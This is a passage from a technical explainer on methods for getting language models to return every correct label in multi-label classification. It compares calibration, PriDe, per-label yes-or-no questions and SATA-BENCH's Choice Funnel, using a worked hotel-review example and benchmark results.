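Training can have a similar effect without repeated passes. *Rigel-Ladon* also measured a decision model with 12 options, which changed its answer on 31% of items across 24 random orders of the options. Training on shuffled options reduced this to 11%, and a layout that processes the options in parallel reduced it to zero.

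PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues developed for multiple-choice questions, takes less computation to correct a model's bias toward certain option letters. It reorders the options in a small share of the questions to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of content. In the other questions, it divides each letter's probability by this estimate. Suppose the estimates for A to D are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and the model gives them 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% on a new question. Dividing gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B.

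### Why rescaling doesn't recover missed labels

Calibration was designed for tasks in which the highest score wins. The hotel review with three correct labels shows what happens when several should win. The probabilities below are invented:

| Label | Review | Empty input | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 60% | 40% | 29% |
| food and drink | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| billing | 10% | 8% | 24% |
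| booking | 8% | 16% | 10% |
| cleanliness | 5% | 5% | 19% |
| staff | 3% | 11% | 5% |

The correction ranks the three correct labels, noise, billing and cleanliness, above all the others. But the scores in the last column don't determine how many labels to return. A cutoff of 20% drops cleanliness, 15% gives the right answer, and 12% adds food and drink. A program that takes the highest score still returns only "noise".

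A cutoff that works for this review may fail on the next, because the calibrated scores still add up to 1 no matter how many labels are correct.

*SATA-BENCH* tested this combination on its seven smaller models, using its usual threshold on first-token probabilities as the baseline. Adding an adapted version of PriDe lowered exact match, precision and recall for all seven. For Mistral-8B, exact match fell from 14.73% to 8.91% and recall from 53.2% to 38.0%.

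The correction itself seems to have gone wrong. The lack of a stopping rule can't explain this drop, because the baseline lacks one too. The measure of how unevenly a model chooses among letters rose from 11.4 to 152.2 in Mistral-8B, and to between 134 and 175 in the other models. With up to 15 options, the late letters may have very low estimates, and dividing by them inflates small differences. A letter that normally gets 1% and now gets 2% has a ratio of 2, higher than any letter's in the PriDe example. The threshold may also have been unsuitable for the new scale.

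PriDe did help when added to Choice Funnel, a procedure that picks one label at a time. It raised exact match by 2.4 to 3.8 points in three models. A correction that reorders labels helps choose the next label, but the procedure needs a separate way to decide when to stop.

### One yes-or-no question per label

The most direct way to avoid competition between labels is to ask about each one separately:

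1. Put the text and a single candidate label into a prompt.
2. Ask whether the label applies.
3. Compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and keep the label if "yes" is higher.
4. Repeat this for every candidate.

A program can ask the model about each label in a separate question. Ma and colleagues used a version that asks whether the label is "reasonable". The hotel review needs six questions, one per label. Each label has its own probability, so all three correct ones can exceed 50%. The model can't stop early because the program asks about every label, and the order of the candidates has no effect because the prompt doesn't list them.

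A model that answers "yes" or "no" for each label can still select too many or too few if it generally prefers one answer. Answering this way, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B found 89.5% of the correct options in *SATA-BENCH*, but its precision was only 40.3%. The number of options it selected was off by an average of 5.7 per question, and 0.12% of its answers were exactly right.

Here calibration can change the count. Suppose the model gives the following probabilities of "yes" for the hotel review:

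| Label | Probability of "yes" | Above 50% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 97% | yes | yes |
| food and drink | 70% | yes | no |
| billing | 92% | yes | yes |
| booking | 66% | yes | no |
| cleanliness | 85% | yes | yes |
| staff | 55% | yes | no |

At a cutoff of 50%, the model accepts all six labels. If it gives "yes" a probability of 75% even for an empty review, contextual calibration raises the cutoff to 75%, and only the three correct labels remain. Real probabilities will rarely separate so neatly, but moving the cutoff at least addresses the bias toward "yes".

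### The highest probability at any step

Because a label's probability can change sharply from one step of a written list to the next, Ma and colleagues also tested a method that uses all the steps:

1. Let the model write its list as usual.
2. Record the probabilities of all labels each time it begins a new one.
3. Give each label the highest probability it had at any step.

Suppose the model writes "noise, billing" for the hotel review and then stops:

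| Label | First step | Second step | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 80% | 1% | 80% |
| billing | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| cleanliness | 4% | 15% | 15% |
| food and drink | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| booking | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| staff | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The final scores no longer have to add up to one, so noise and billing can both be high. Cleanliness now ranks third, but it still gets only 15%. A third step might have raised its probability, but the model stopped before taking it.

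If the model always writes the most probable label, this method can never add a label to the list with a cutoff of 50%, because any other label has at most half of the probability at that step. Recovering a missed label requires a lower cutoff, which someone has to choose using texts with known labels.

Ma and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The scores are F1, calculated for each text and then averaged:

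| Method | GoEmotions | MFRC | Model calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels the model wrote | 0.39 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Highest probability at any step | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1 |
| One question per label | 0.43 | 0.51 | 7 and 6 |
| One question per pair of labels | 0.41 | 0.41 | 28 and 21 |

Taking the highest probability changed the F1 score only on MFRC, the dataset of moral values. Asking separate questions improved results on emotions but worsened them on moral values. Asking which label in each pair fits better required the most model calls and never gave the best results.

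The method more clearly improves the probabilities. On GoEmotions, a measure that heavily penalizes near-zero probabilities for labels that annotators chose fell from 24.1 to 4.0. Part of this gain is automatic, because the comparison gave every label that the model didn't write a probability of almost zero. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.64 and 0.82 after training on the same tasks. With a full set of labelled texts, training a classifier may therefore work better than correcting a prompt.

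### Choice Funnel

*SATA-BENCH* proposes Choice Funnel, which turns a multi-label question into a series of single choices:

1. Show the model the text and all the candidates, and correct the first-token probabilities with PriDe.
2. Keep the most probable candidate and remove it from the list.
3. Add the option "None of the above" and ask again.
4. Repeat until the model chooses "None of the above" or a threshold ends the process.

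For the hotel review, the rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Most probable option | Its probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | noise | 55% | Keep and remove |
| 2 | billing | 62% | Keep and remove |
| 3 | cleanliness | 71% | Keep and remove |
| 4 | None of the above | 58% | Stop |

Once the noise label is gone from the list, it can't take probability from billing or cleanliness. The model can also indicate explicitly that no other label fits. In an ordinary list, it can indicate this only by closing the bracket.

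The pseudocode and the main text give opposite rules for the threshold. In the pseudocode, the program stops after it keeps an option whose probability is *above* the threshold, which the researchers set at 90% for all models. In the main text, it stops when the probability falls *below* the threshold. Under the main text's rule, the hotel example would end in the first round, because the probability of "noise" is only 55%.

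The pseudocode is probably right. The researchers explain that several correct options share the probability at first, and that the last correct one gets more once the others are gone, so a high probability would signal that the list is complete. The number of calls also fits this reading. When the threshold was the only stopping rule, three models averaged 2.7 to 4.5 calls per question, including the calls for PriDe. A program that stopped at the first probability below 90% would often stop immediately.

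Even so, the rule is risky. The large instruction-tuned Llama 3 model that Ma and colleagues studied often gave its first label nearly 100% when more labels were to follow. Choice Funnel would then stop after one label and create the very omission it should prevent. *SATA-BENCH* reports what happens without the threshold, when only "None of the above" ends the process:

| Model and stopping rule | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Calls per question |
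|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-7B, both rules | 29.3% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 3.8 |
| Phi3-7B, "None" only | 29.2% | 77.1% | 85.6% | 5.7 |
| Llama3-8B, both rules | 19.9% | 78.7% | 56.2% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B, "None" only | 19.5% | 69.2% | 85.8% | 6.2 |
| Bloomz-7B, both rules | 20.2% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 3.3 |
| Bloomz-7B, "None" only | 12.2% | 55.6% | 89.6% | 8.3 |

Without the threshold, recall rose by 15 to 35 points. Exact match hardly changed for Phi3 and Llama3, but it fell sharply for Bloomz, which accepted too many wrong options. Dropping the threshold makes sense if missed labels matter more than extra ones, provided the model readily chooses "None of the above".

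Rewording that option as "I don't know" raised recall by 1 to 3 points in the same three models but lowered exact match by 1 to 2 points. The pseudocode adds the option only after the first choice, so it always returns at least one label. This suits *SATA-BENCH*, where every question has at least two correct answers. For texts that may have no correct label, the option would have to be available from the start.

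### Comparing accuracy, recall and cost

With both stopping rules, Choice Funnel had a higher exact match than separate yes-or-no questions in all seven models. Recall was more mixed:

| Model | Exact match, yes or no | Exact match, Choice Funnel | Recall, yes or no | Recall, Choice Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 16.5% | 20.2% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Phi3-7B | 25.5% | 29.3% | 72.4% | 70.2% |
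| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.6% | 27.8% | 60.6% | 67.1% |
| Bloomz-7B | 11.9% | 20.2% | 42.7% | 54.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 14.9% | 19.9% | 65.6% | 56.2% |
| Phi4-mini-reasoning | 4.4% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.1% | 14.4% | 89.5% | 45.6% |

*SATA-BENCH* reports an average relative gain of 29.87% in exact match over yes-or-no questions, or 4.6 percentage points, across the first five models. The researchers left the last two, which are reasoning models, out of the average because their low starting scores would have inflated it.

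Five of the seven models had higher recall with yes-or-no questions, although the difference was negligible for Mistral-8B. The two reasoning models had high recall because they answered "yes" far too often. Llama3-8B is a more useful case, because its recall rose by 9 points while its precision fell from 78.7% to 70.3%.

The version of Choice Funnel without a threshold, however, had higher recall and exact match than yes-or-no questions in all three models with published results, and it still needed fewer calls. The evidence is limited to small, older models, prompts without examples and questions with at most 15 or 16 options. It therefore supports the method as a way to reduce omissions in general, but it can't show whether the method corrects omissions caused by examples.

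Asking yes or no about each candidate label took an average of 9.4 calls per question, while the standard Choice Funnel took 3.3, about 64% fewer. The yes-or-no method needs one call per candidate, whereas Choice Funnel's calls grow with the number of labels it keeps. A list of 100 candidates with three correct labels would therefore take 100 calls with yes-or-no questions and about four with Choice Funnel.

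Some calls need less computation than others, however. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, asked separate questions about 24 emotions and related qualities in short texts. If every prompt begins with the same instructions and text, prefix caching lets the computer store its work on that part and process only the new label each time. They report large efficiency gains without a loss of accuracy. Yes-or-no questions can also run at the same time, while each round of Choice Funnel must wait for the previous one.

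Putting several questions into one prompt also saves calls. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested this with eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets. Asking up to ten coding questions per prompt gave results comparable to asking them one at a time. Six models also stayed within 2 points of their normal accuracy with up to 100 tweets in a prompt. The researchers calculate that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls with one text and one variable per prompt, but only 4,000 with 25 texts and all four variables per prompt.

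Those results are about accuracy, not about how many labels a model misses. Combined questions can also fail, as they did with the diffusion models that almost always filled the first slot with "yes". Comparing recall from combined and separate questions on a few hundred texts is therefore worthwhile before combining them.

### Matching the correction to the cause

The same missing label can call for different corrections. If a model answers only "noise" for the hotel review, a few extra prompts can narrow down the cause:

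| What the test finds | Likely cause | Correction | Calls for the hotel review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Noise" also gets a high probability for empty or unrelated reviews | Skewed scores | Calibration | 1, plus 3 for each new set of examples |
| The answer changes when noise and cleanliness trade places | A preference for a fixed position | Averaging over rotated lists | 6 |
| The model says "yes" to billing and cleanliness in separate questions, but not to the wrong labels | An early stop | Separate questions, or Choice Funnel without the threshold | 6, or about 4 |

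The first test works best with several unrelated reviews, since "N/A" may have a bias of its own. It must also use the original examples in their original order. If the high probability disappears when the examples change, balancing or shuffling them may be simpler than correcting the scores.

If the model stops early because each example has only one label, adding examples with several labels would help and requires no extra calls to the model. Calibration would not lengthen the answers. Telling the model how many labels to give would also help, but this number is rarely known in advance.

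When the causes occur together, the order of the corrections matters. A program that keeps the top three labels will add food and drink if the scores are still skewed, so it should correct the scores before deciding how many labels to keep. Choice Funnel corrects them first in every round. Rotating its candidates as well would take 21 calls instead of 4 over four rounds with six candidates, six again including "None of the above", five, and four. Asking about each label separately would take only six calls, and there would be no list order to correct.

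Many of these methods also need label probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Asking a separate question about each label still works if the model only writes "yes" or "no", and Choice Funnel still works if PriDe and the threshold are both removed. If the retriever left out a label, only a longer shortlist or a better retriever can help.
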